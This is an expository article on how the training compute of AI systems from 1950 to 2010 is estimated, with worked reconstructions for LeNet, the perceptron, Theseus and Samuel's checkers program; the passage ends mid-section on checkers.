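# Training compute of AI systems before deep learning, 1950 to 2010

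## What training compute measures and which systems it covers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit a learning system to data. Researchers use it to compare AI systems of very different ages and kinds on one scale, since they can attempt the count for a machine from 1957 as well as for one built this year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) names better algorithms, more data and more computing as the three drivers of progress in AI, and of these only computing is easy to express as a number.

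Almost nobody who built a learning system between 1950 and 2010 reported its training compute. Later researchers estimated it from whatever network sizes, machine speeds and training times the old papers mention. The best-known finding from these estimates is that training compute doubled roughly every two years for half a century, about as fast as Moore's law, and then began to grow much faster.

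### Counting operations

A learning system is a program or machine that learns part of its behaviour from examples or experience. It stores what it learns as adjustable numbers. In a neural network, a system loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, these numbers are called weights, and each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. A network that reads handwritten digits multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sums on until it produces a prediction. During training, a procedure compares the prediction with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. A training run is this whole process, from the starting weights to the final ones.

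Nearly all the computation in a training run is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A unit with 400 inputs needs 400 multiplications and about 400 additions to compute its weighted sum, or about 800 FLOP per example. Ten passes through a thousand examples take about 8 million FLOP, not counting the arithmetic for adjusting the weights.

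Published counts of training compute use the term "FLOP" (floating-point operations) loosely. OpenAI counts any addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers, and concedes that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Many early machines worked in whole numbers. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart of the most widely used dataset, the counts for those machines are of integer operations, with no adjustment to make them comparable. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but some papers count the pair as one, so confusing the two conventions can cause an error of a factor of two.

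FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed, while FLOP measures the total number of operations. A computer that sustains a million FLOP/s for a day performs 86.4 billion FLOP, and a machine a hundred times slower reaches the same total in a hundred days. OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day, sounds like a speed but is a total. It is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁰. OpenAI's count for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, which agrees with the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP given by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models.

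Training compute figures usually leave out part of a project's computation. Developers often train a system many times to settle choices such as the number of layers, but papers seldom record those attempts. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts only the final training run, which produces the system's weights.

Charts of training compute almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up stands for multiplication by ten, because the values are too far apart for an ordinary one. Epoch AI's figures run from 40 operations for Theseus, a maze-solving mechanical mouse that Bell Laboratories showed in 1950, to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for a language model of 2007. If an ordinary axis gave the language model a height of one metre, LeNet-5, a well-known digit reader of 1998, would be two thousandths of a millimetre above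 the baseline, and everything from the 1950s would be lower than the width of an atom. On a logarithmic axis all of them are visible. Steady doubling also appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction has an error bar of the same length wherever it is on the chart.

### Training a system and running it

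Training compute excludes inference, which is the arithmetic a system does each time it is used after training, when its weights normally stay fixed. Inference can easily take more compute in total than training, because developers train a system once and users may run it millions of times. In 2018, OpenAI judged that most of the compute then devoted to neural networks went to inference. It chose to measure training because it expected the compute used to train a single model to be a better guide to that model's capability than other available measures, such as the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre.

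Training compute is a poor guide to how much computing some famous systems did. IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, used special-purpose chips to search an enormous number of possible continuations, but it did this computing during the game. Epoch AI lists Deep Blue without a figure for training compute. The same table does give figures for two earlier IBM game programs, both of which adjusted their own parameters based on play. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 is listed at 4.3 × 10⁸ operations, and the backgammon program TD-Gammon of 1992 at 1.8 × 10¹³.

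However, an empty cell does not mean that a system used no training compute. Epoch AI also has no figure for the 1995 support vector machine, which learns from examples. Ten of the 22 systems in that table from 1950 to 1980 lack a figure. For most of them, the most likely reason is that the surviving descriptions have too little detail for an estimate.

Expert systems have zero training compute by definition, however powerful the computer or expensive the project, because no procedure fits their rules to data. Engineers question specialists, write down what the specialists know as if–then rules, and have a program chain the rules together. A medical system might hold a rule that a certain cell shape and a certain reaction to a stain point to a certain bacterium.

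OpenAI leaves expert systems out of its historical analysis, though it notes in a footnote that they attracted substantial investment in the period. This omission bears on the analysis's claim that "AI winters", the slumps in funding and enthusiasm for the field, had little effect on the compute used to train models. The claim may well be right about learning systems. But much of the money that entered and left AI in the 1980s was for expert systems, so a chart without them could look smooth even as that business collapsed, which makes it weak evidence about the fortunes of AI as a whole.

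The datasets' entry rules draw the same boundary. Sevilla and colleagues require an "explicit learning component" and experimental results. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules for its database, also requires that someone actually trained the system, and gives two examples from the early 1950s. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC) qualifies as one of the first neural learning machines, even though no paper is devoted to it. An important theoretical work on "neural-analog reinforcement systems" from the same years does not qualify because it describes no trained machine.

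### Three things that go by the name of Moore's law

The central finding about the period is a comparison with Moore's law, which comes from a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but beyond some point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He based the projection on a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

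The familiar two-year figure came a decade later. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together about 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit and device design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought this source was nearly used up, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

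A third version, with a doubling every 18 months, is also common. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces it to David House, an executive at Intel, the company Moore co-founded. In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore complained that he had been misquoted and said, "I never said 18 months". Mollick (2006) finds it odd that an industry could regard the law as its "only stable ruler" when Moore himself changed the rate within ten years. In the literature on training compute, Sevilla and colleagues cite the 1965 article for a doubling every two years, though Moore gave that rate only in 1975. Over sixty years, a quantity doubles 40 times at the 18-month rate and 30 times at the 24-month rate, a difference of about a thousandfold in the result. A statement that some quantity "tracks Moore's law" is therefore imprecise unless it specifies the doubling time.

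The larger confusion about Moore's law is over what doubles. Strictly, the law concerns the number of transistors that manufacturers can economically fit on a chip. As Sevilla and colleagues note, people often simplify it to a doubling of computer performance, which can mean either the speed of a machine or the speed that a given sum of money buys.

Machine speed depends only partly on transistor counts. Hennessey's (2020) slides on the history of processors list growth in transistor count under Moore's law, and separately list a rise in clock rate, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, from 3 million to 4 billion. Clock rates could rise because smaller transistors also used less power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. When Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single processor no longer kept up. The National Research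 Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) covers the end of rapid growth in single-processor speed and the turn to many processors working in parallel. So in the last few years before 2010, growth in transistor counts "in line with Moore's law" did not mean equal growth in the speed of a program running on one processor.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. It can improve while the fastest machine gets no faster, if ordinary machines get cheaper, and a rich laboratory can buy more speed in a year when price-performance does not change. For a research group with a constant budget, price-performance determines how much training it can afford. Moore's series of transistor counts begins with a single transistor in 1959, nine years after Theseus was built and when the first perceptrons, simple networks that learned to sort patterns, were already running.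 For the 1950s, training compute therefore has to be compared with the speed or price of whole computers instead of with "Moore's law" transistor counts.

### The two datasets and the end of the period

Most of the evidence comes from two sources. The first is an addendum to *AI and compute* that Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2019. It extended the original analysis, which covered 2012 to 2018, back to 1959 with about ten older systems. These were chosen because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were documented in enough detail for an estimate. The addendum's chart has no system between a perceptron of 1959 and NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. The second source is the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, which has 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Their main trend line for the years before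 2010 is based on 19 of these. To be included in the dataset, a system had to advance the state of the art and also be notable in another way, such as having more than a thousand citations or being historically important. The two sources are not fully independent, since Sevilla and colleagues estimated missing figures with the methods that OpenAI had published.

Epoch AI took over the later dataset as the start of its public database, which is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database held 3,731 models in November 2026, 1,429 of them with a figure for training compute. Very little of the growth concerns the early decades. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010, and Epoch AI describes its coverage of those years as "quite sparse", drawn from textbooks and reviews without a systematic search. The early entries are therefore roughly the systems that later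 authors thought worth remembering, and a large training run from 1975 that led nowhere is unlikely to be among them.

The period ends where growth in training compute speeds up. Compute had been doubling every two years, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the doubling time for the largest language models since 2020 at 5.2 months. The date of the change is debatable. OpenAI places it in 2012, the year of AlexNet, which its developers trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. These chips were designed for video games but are also good at the arithmetic of neural networks. OpenAI notes that few researchers used them for machine learning before 2012.

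Sevilla and colleagues prefer to date the start of deep learning to 2010 rather than 2012. They point out that researchers had trained networks on graphics processors since at least 2006, and that by 2010 some networks were as deep as AlexNet and had highly competitive results. Speech recognition specialists also came to accept deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition. Sevilla and colleagues see no sudden jump in the data at either date, and moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 changes their fitted doubling time for the early period by less than two months.

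## How the compute of an old training run is reconstructed

Researchers estimate the training compute of an old system either from its design or from the computer it ran on. In the first method, operation counting, they start with the size of the system and calculate how much arithmetic training must have required. In the second, a hardware-time estimate, they multiply the speed of the machine by the length of the run. OpenAI used both methods in 2018, and the later datasets use them with small changes.

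Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its database's figures are produced, gives preference to the count when a paper has enough detail for either method. Unlike a count, a hardware-time estimate requires a guess at how well the program used the machine. For early work a count is often the only option, because many papers don't mention the computer or how long it ran. Our World in Data also lists estimates based on a system's cost and on its scores on standard tests. The test-score method requires many comparable systems with known compute that were scored on the same tests, so it can't be used for nearly all systems before 2010.

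### Operation counting

For a network trained by back-propagation, which passes the output error backwards to find how each weight should change, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gives this formula, here in slightly plainer words:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes

A connection carries one unit's output to another unit. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition per example, which is why there is a factor of 2. A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole training set, so the number of examples times the number of passes gives the total number of times the network processes an example.

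The factor of 3 accounts for the forward and backward passes of a training step. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* that the backward pass makes two calculations in each layer. The first is how the error depends on each weight, which the program uses to adjust the weights. The second is how the error depends on each of the layer's inputs, which the program uses to work out the adjustments for the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a full step takes about three times as much.

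This is only approximate. The second job isn't needed for the lowest layer, which has nothing below it. Changing the weights also takes some arithmetic. The amount is negligible in modern programs, which add up the corrections from a large batch of examples and change the weights once, but many early programs changed them after every example. In that case Sevilla and colleagues put the backward pass of an ordinary layer at three forward passes instead of two. The 3 in the formula then becomes a 4, a difference of a third, which is small for estimates of this kind.

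A worse mistake is to count weights when the formula uses connections. The two numbers are nearly equal in a fully connected network, and a common shortcut for language models is to count six operations per weight per example. But a convolutional network, the usual design for reading images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so each weight is used in many connections. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes a 1989 digit reader with 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. The shortcut would underestimate its training compute by a factor of 38.

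The guides can also produce estimates that are too high. Epoch AI and Sevilla and colleagues both list a formula for convolutional layers that multiplies by the size of the image instead of the size of the filter. Sevilla and colleagues apply it to a layer with 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels in 5 channels, and get about 10¹² operations per image. The layer has 640,000 outputs, and each needs 125 multiplications and about as many additions, so the true number is about 1.6 × 10⁸, lower by a factor of 6,400. Counting connections avoids this error, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it as the more precise rule of thumb.

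The formula does not fit systems that learned in some other way, which includes nearly all systems before 1986. Estimating their compute requires working through each system's learning procedure and counting its operations. OpenAI reimplemented the older systems where it could and used a program to count the operations.

### Machine speed and training time

The hardware-time formula is:

training compute = processors × peak speed × training time × utilisation

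Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a processor could perform if it did nothing but arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the program achieves. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied the peak speed of two graphics processors (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each) by five and a half days and a utilisation of 33%. The result, 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, is about 7% above the operation count for the same network.

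No program runs at peak speed for long, because processors often wait for numbers to arrive from memory or for each other, and some steps cannot be divided evenly among them. Sevilla and colleagues measured utilisation between 30% and 75% when they trained convolutional networks on single graphics processors. When OpenAI had no better information, it assumed 33% for graphics processors and 17% for CPUs, "based on our own experience".

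The relevant figure before 2010 is the 17% of peak speed for CPUs, since almost all training ran on them. But OpenAI's experience was with the machines of the 2010s, and there is no obvious reason why the same share should hold for a workstation of 1989 or a mainframe of 1959. Evidence from the period is scarce. Le Cun and colleagues moved their trained digit reader to a signal-processing chip with a peak of 12.5 million multiply-adds per second, where it classified more than 30 digits per second. At 98,442 multiply-adds per digit, that is at least 24% of the peak. The chip was running a finished network rather than training one, and it was built for this kind of arithmetic, so 24% is probably high for a workstation.

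### Three digit readers, estimated both ways

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built three networks that read handwritten digits, and described them in enough detail to allow both methods. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the earliest, which was trained on digits from envelopes in the US mail. The network has 64,660 connections, so one forward pass takes about 129,000 operations and a full training step about 388,000. One pass through the 7,291 training images takes 2.8 billion operations, and the 23 passes total 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

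The network with 98,442 connections came from the same group in the same year. Its training set combined the 7,291 handwritten digits with 2,549 printed ones, and training took 30 passes. Its training compute comes to 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

LeNet-5, from 1998, has 340,908 connections. It was trained on 60,000 images for 20 passes, which took 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP. In one experiment, its developers added 540,000 artificially distorted images to the training set but kept the length of the training session the same, so the network saw each image about twice. An estimator who multiplied the enlarged set by 20 passes would get ten times the actual compute.

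For the hardware-time estimates, the papers give the machine and the number of days. Both 1989 networks trained for about three days on Sun Microsystems workstations, the zip-code network on a Sun-4/260 and the other on a newer SPARCstation 1. Sun advertised the SPARCstation 1 at about 1.4 million FLOP/s, and the Sun-4/260 was roughly as fast. At 17% utilisation, three days on either comes to about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. LeNet-5 took two to three days on a single 200-megahertz processor that could do at most one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, or 400 million FLOP/s. At 17% utilisation, that is between 1.2 and 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP.

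| Network | Operation count | Hardware-time estimate | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Network with 98,442 connections, 1989 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.2–1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹² |

The close agreement for the zip-code network is partly luck. For the other 1989 network, the hardware-time estimate is about a third of the count, and for LeNet-5 it is five to seven times the count. If the counts are right, the SPARCstation ran at nearly half its advertised speed, while the 1998 processor ran at only 2% to 4% of its peak. Part of the reason is that the SPARCstation's rating was measured on a test program, while the 1998 processor's 400 million is a theoretical maximum. A single utilisation figure cannot suit both kinds of rating, and old documents mix them freely.

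These gaps are much larger than those OpenAI found for recent systems. It published both estimates for five networks built between 2012 and 2017, and the two never differed by more than a factor of 1.5. All five networks ran on graphics processors with well-documented peak speeds.

The hardware-time method fails when a small network is trained on a very fast machine. A 2022 re-implementation of the zip-code network completed all 23 passes in about 90 seconds on a laptop, using similar digits from a later collection because the original images seem to be lost. Training was slower on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor with a peak of 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, because a network this small, trained on one image at a time, leaves most of the chip idle. Even 90 seconds on an A100 at 33% utilisation would come to 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 9,000 times the arithmetic that the network needs.

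### A discrepancy of 23 times

The figures Epoch AI lists for two of the three networks are within 15% of the operation counts, but its figure for the zip-code network is 23 times too high.

The reported training time of three days rules out the higher figure of 1.5 × 10¹² operations. To perform that many, the Sun-4/260 would have had to sustain 5.8 million FLOP/s, about four times the advertised speed of the newer SPARCstation. The lower figure of 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations would have required only 0.25 million FLOP/s.

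The details of the training procedure also do not explain the gap. Both 1989 networks used a variant of back-propagation that also estimates how quickly the slope of the error changes. If the program did this for every image, the backward work would roughly double, raising the factor of 3 to about 5 and the count to 1.1 × 10¹¹. The faulty formula for convolutional layers does not explain the gap either, since it would give about 3.5 × 10¹¹.

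The most likely explanation for the ratio is that someone multiplied by the number of passes twice. The network made 23 passes, and 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 23 is 1.5 × 10¹². For example, they may have taken the 167,693 presentations of an image (7,291 × 23) as the size of the training set, then multiplied by 23 again. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and the actual cause is unknown.

By Epoch AI's figures, the zip-code network used eight times as much compute as the group's other 1989 network, and LeNet-5, nine years later, used less than twice as much as the zip-code network. By the counts, the zip-code network used the least compute of the three, and LeNet-5 used 38 times as much as the zip-code network. With the higher figure, the zip-code network also set a record for training compute among the systems in the dataset up to that time. With the lower figure, that record belongs to the other 1989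 network, which the database dates four days earlier.

Sevilla and colleagues list incorrect calculations among the limitations of their dataset. They attached their working to each figure so that others could check it, but received few corrections after publication. Epoch AI asks reviewers of new entries to check whether a system used much more or less compute than others from the same year, but does not ask them to repeat every calculation. The zip-code figure is eight times the next highest for 1989, which is unusual but not absurd, since systems from the same year often differ a hundredfold.

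### Difficulties peculiar to the period

The training compute of the digit readers is easy to reconstruct because they did ordinary floating-point arithmetic on a known machine, and their papers give the size of the network, the size of the training set and the number of passes through it. Most systems from before the late 1980s lack at least one of these.

Treating an early program's integer operations as equal to floating-point ones is reasonable in an operation count but causes more trouble in hardware-time estimates, because manufacturers quoted speeds in additions or instructions per second. On many early computers a multiplication took several times as long as an addition, and a large share of a program's instructions move data or control which instruction runs next. Sun advertised the SPARCstation 1 at 12.5 million instructions per second, nine times its floating-point speed. Machines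 without floating-point circuits performed each floating-point operation as many integer ones, so a count of the machine's steps can be well over ten times the number of multiplications and additions in the learning procedure.

Some of the first learning machines were analogue. The Mark I Perceptron, built at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, stored its weights as the settings of variable resistors, which electric motors turned during training. Currents flowing through the resistors did the multiplying, and they added up where the wires met. Such a machine performs no discrete operations, so its "training compute" is the number of operations a digital computer would need to imitate it. The estimator has to decide which operations to count. Many inputs were either on or off, so a program could skip every connection from an input that was off, and it could also skip the weight adjustments whenever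 the machine's answer was already right. Counting or omitting the skippable steps is equally valid, but counting them can make the figure several times higher. A hardware-time estimate is impossible because the machine has no speed in operations per second.

Sevilla and colleagues note that some papers leave out information needed for an estimate, such as the total training time. Where a paper does not identify the processor, they suggest using the average peak speed of the hardware in other papers from the same year. Their table of averages starts in 2012. An average for earlier decades would be much less informative, because laboratories in the same year used anything from a desktop machine to a supercomputer. When compute is estimated by counting operations, a missing number of passes through the training data is just as serious a problem. Some researchers trained until the error stopped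 falling and did not report how long that took, and the number of passes can range from one to many thousands.

**Unreported trial runs.** The datasets count only the final training run, which can leave out a lot of earlier work. For example, Le Cun and colleagues made the 1989 network with 98,442 connections by starting with an earlier network that had about four times as many free weights and removing the less useful ones with a technique called Optimal Brain Damage. The count of 1.7 × 10¹¹ excludes the compute used to train the larger network and to work out which weights to remove. Epoch AI includes the compute of an earlier model when a new one uses it as a component, but it is hard to say whether a pruned ancestor is a component. Counting only final runs at least treats all systems alike. If trial runs had always used the same multiple of the final run's compute, leaving them out would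 lower every figure by the same factor and not affect the growth rate, but nobody has the records to check whether they did.

A program that learns a game through self-play also uses compute to generate its training examples. Suppose a network scores 20 possible moves, picks the best one and then adjusts its weights. Scoring takes 20 forward passes, and the adjustment takes the equivalent of about two more. The usual formula counts only three in total, so it misses about six-sevenths of the compute. Whether choosing moves is part of "fitting the system" is a matter of definition, but including it raises the estimate about sevenfold in this example. The definition affects estimates for TD-Gammon, the 1992 backgammon program, among others.

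OpenAI's calculation for DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, counts only the training updates and leaves out the compute used to choose moves. This has little effect on the total, because each update trained on 32 stored moments of play at once and so took as much compute as 96 forward passes, far more than choosing a move. Early game programs usually learned from each position once, as they played, so choosing moves can account for most of their training compute.

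### Stated error margins

For systems from 2012 on, OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three, and it confirmed the details of most systems with the people who built them. For older systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because computer designs varied widely and many papers left out hardware details.

Sevilla and colleagues are more confident, expecting most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. They base this margin on a few papers for which they could compare an operation count with a hardware-time estimate, and they apply it to the whole dataset, from 1952 to 2022. To calculate the uncertainty of their growth rates, they repeatedly multiply each estimate by a random number between one half and two and refit the trend.

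That margin is reasonable for a well-documented network on a modern graphics processor, but it seems too narrow for the early decades. The two methods differ by a factor of about three for one of the 1989 networks and five to seven for LeNet-5, and these are among the best-described systems of their time. The choice of conventions for analogue machines and self-play can add a further factor of several. OpenAI's margin of an order of magnitude is more believable for systems before 2010, although a careful count from a complete description can be much more accurate. A wider margin may matter less for the fitted growth rate, because independent errors partly cancel over a long trend.

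Epoch AI labels its entries individually. In its guide to estimation, each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Margin in either direction | Ratio of highest to lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | about 10 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 100 |
| Speculative | factor of about 30 | about 1,000 |

An entry is "Confident" if the developers reported everything needed for the estimate, or if the only assumption is a mild one, such as a utilisation between 30% and 50%. It is "Likely" if an input is more doubtful, and "Speculative" if the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for things nobody reported, such as the training time or the hardware. Each entry has a single label for its training compute, number of weights and training set size, based on the least certain of the three, so a system with a solid compute figure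 can have a low-confidence label because the size of its training set is vague.

The labels describe uncertainty about the inputs and don't account for mistakes in the calculation. The zip-code network is described completely, which would normally justify a "Confident" label, but its listed figure is wrong by a factor that only the "Speculative" range would cover. Epoch AI's older guide let reviewers label an entry "Wrong" once someone had noticed such a mistake.

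## The first learning machines, from Theseus to the neocognitron

Most learning machines built before 1986 had their own learning procedures, and their hardware ranged from telephone relays to mainframe computers. Epoch AI's training-compute figures for them therefore count different things. Simple arithmetic suggests what the estimator counted for most of the machines.

| System | Epoch AI's date | What learning changed | Operations |
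|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | A direction for each square of a maze | 40 |
| Mark I Perceptron | 1957 | The settings of 512 association units | 6.9 × 10⁵ |
| Pandemonium | 1959 | Weights on features of Morse code | 6.0 × 10⁸ |
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | The formula for scoring a position | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| Perceptron (1960 paper) | 1960 | Simulated association units | 7.2 × 10⁸ |
| ADALINE | 1960 | 17 weights | 6.6 × 10³ |
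| Cognitron | 1975 | Connection strengths | 5.2 × 10⁶ |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | Connection strengths | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| ASE+ACE | 1983 | 324 weights | 3.2 × 10⁸ |

### Theseus

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built Theseus at Bell Laboratories. It was a metal mouse on a board of 25 squares, pulled by a magnet on a motorised arm under the board. Telephone relays (switches operated by an electric current), also under the board, stored one of four directions for each square. When the mouse ran into a wall, the circuit rotated the stored direction by a quarter turn and the mouse tried again. The relays therefore ended up storing the direction in which the mouse had last left each square, and on a second run these directions took it to the goal without detours. According to MIT Technology Review, the walls were movable, so Theseus had to learn each new layout.

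Theseus satisfies Epoch AI's entry rules, but it did no arithmetic. The figure of 40 probably comes from the maze, a five-by-five grid with 40 places where a wall can stand between neighbouring squares. If so, the estimator counted one operation for learning whether each place had a wall.

Walls are a strange thing to count, because Theseus stored 25 directions (50 bits) rather than walls, and it could reach the goal without touching many walls. An estimator could just as well count every direction the mouse tried, which would depend on the layout, or every relay that opened or closed, which would give a much larger number. None of these is a count of additions and multiplications. The next figure in the table, for the Mark I Perceptron, is 17,000 times higher, but that ratio has little meaning. OpenAI's chart avoids this problem because it starts with the perceptron.

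### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron as a simplified model of how a brain might learn to recognise patterns. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the hardware version, which had three layers of units. In the first, 400 photocells behind a camera lens registered which parts of an image were bright. Fixed and effectively random wiring connected them to 512 association units, each of which switched on if enough of its photocells were active. The association units fed up to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer.

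Learning changed only the last step. Each association unit had a stored value, which set how strongly it pushed its response unit towards "on" or "off" when it was active. A response unit added up these pushes and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. In the error-correction procedure, the operator showed the machine a pattern and did nothing if the answer was right. If it was wrong, the machine shifted the value of every active association unit slightly towards the right answer. Inactive units kept their values because they had not contributed to the error.

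The operator could also use "forced learning", in which a switch held the response unit at the desired answer while the machine strengthened the active units' links to that unit. In a third mode, the machine sorted patterns into classes without being given any answers.

Erasing these values took time because motors had to turn the resistors that held them. The manual tells operators to turn the reset switch, wait about ten minutes until the motors become inaudible, and then repeat the process with the switch in a second position.

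Rosenblatt's group first simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704, a large vacuum-tube computer that cost $2 million. At a press demonstration in July 1958, the 704 learned to tell squares marked on the left from squares marked on the right after about fifty attempts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the New York Times report, according to which the planned special-purpose machine was expected to be finished in 1959 at a cost of $100,000.

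Epoch AI dates the Mark I to January 1957, which is about two years too early. That is the date of the report in which Rosenblatt proposed a perceptron. Epoch AI's rule is that someone must have trained the system, so the entry belongs in 1959 or 1960, and OpenAI uses 1959.

Epoch AI's figure of 6.9 × 10⁵ operations for the perceptron may have been read off OpenAI's chart. The perceptron is the first point on that chart, and the lowest marked level is 10⁻¹⁴ petaflop/s-days, or about 8.6 × 10⁵ operations. Epoch AI's figure converts to 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ petaflop/s-days, just below that level.

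The figure of 6.9 × 10⁵ operations is about right for one simple training session. For one response unit, adding up 512 values and then correcting them takes about 1,000 additions per trial. A digital simulation would also have to work out which association units are active. Each photocell could feed up to 40 of them, so there are at most 16,000 connections, which raises the total to about 17,000 additions per trial. The figure therefore covers about 40 trials if the fixed connections are counted and about 700 if they are not. Fifty trials, as in the press demonstration, would take between 5 × 10⁴ and 8.5 × 10⁵ operations.

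The same check gives a very different result for the entry based on Rosenblatt's 1960 paper on simulated perceptrons. For a perceptron of the Mark I's size, 7.2 × 10⁸ operations would be enough for 42,000 trials with the wiring included, or about 700,000 without it. Teaching a perceptron to tell left from right did not take that many trials. The paper reports a programme of simulations, and the figure could be a total for many of them. It could also be an estimate based on computer time. The 704 carried out about 40,000 simple instructions per second, and five hours at that speed is exactly 7.2 × 10⁸. Many other combinations of speed and time give the same product, so this is only a guess.

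The lower of the two perceptron entries fits a single training session on a small machine, counting only arithmetic. The higher one, about a thousand times larger, fits hours of computer time, counting every instruction a general-purpose computer needs to simulate a device whose parts work simultaneously. The gap therefore does not mean that perceptrons grew a thousandfold. Either number is defensible as the compute of "the perceptron" around 1960, and the trend line for the early decades depends on which one is used.

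### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). To choose a move, it looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, usually at least three moves deep and sometimes as many as 20 when pieces were being exchanged, and scored each resulting position. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways of making such a program improve with experience.

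The first was rote learning. The program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, each with the score that the look-ahead had produced. If it looked three moves ahead and found a saved position whose score reflected three further moves, it in effect looked six moves ahead without further searching. It then saved the six-move score for the current position, which could deepen a later search in the same way.

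To save tape space and search time, the program gave each saved position an age, halved that age whenever the position proved useful, and deleted positions that grew too old. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endgames, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that the middle game would need a library at least 20 times larger.

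Samuel's second method, which he called learning by generalisation, changed the scoring formula. The formula was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as control of the centre or the number of squares a side could move to, plus a fixed term for the difference in pieces. The program drew the 16 features from a list of 38. After repeated failures with simpler arrangements, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula during each game, while Beta kept the same one.

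Alpha was not given the true values of positions, so it used its own look-ahead as a substitute. It scored each position and compared that score with the one its look-ahead produced on its next turn. The second score was usually more reliable because it took account of more moves. If the second score was higher, the first had been too low, and the features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight. The program recorded how often each feature had correctly indicated whether the score should rise or fall, and set the weights accordingly. It also regularly replaced the least useful feature with one from the reserve list.

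If Alpha won the game, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, which was meant to move Alpha away from a formula that small changes could not improve.

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, but by the end people who played the program called it a better-than-average player. After several changes, Alpha won 18 games of a second series of 28, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warns that the two results are not strictly comparable because Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series.

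### Four counts for the same program

Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its author in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". This agrees with the other details in the paper. Games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so 28 games had about 1,900 moves. Playing them in 8 to 10 hours would take 15 to 19 seconds per move, within the usual limit of about 30 seconds.

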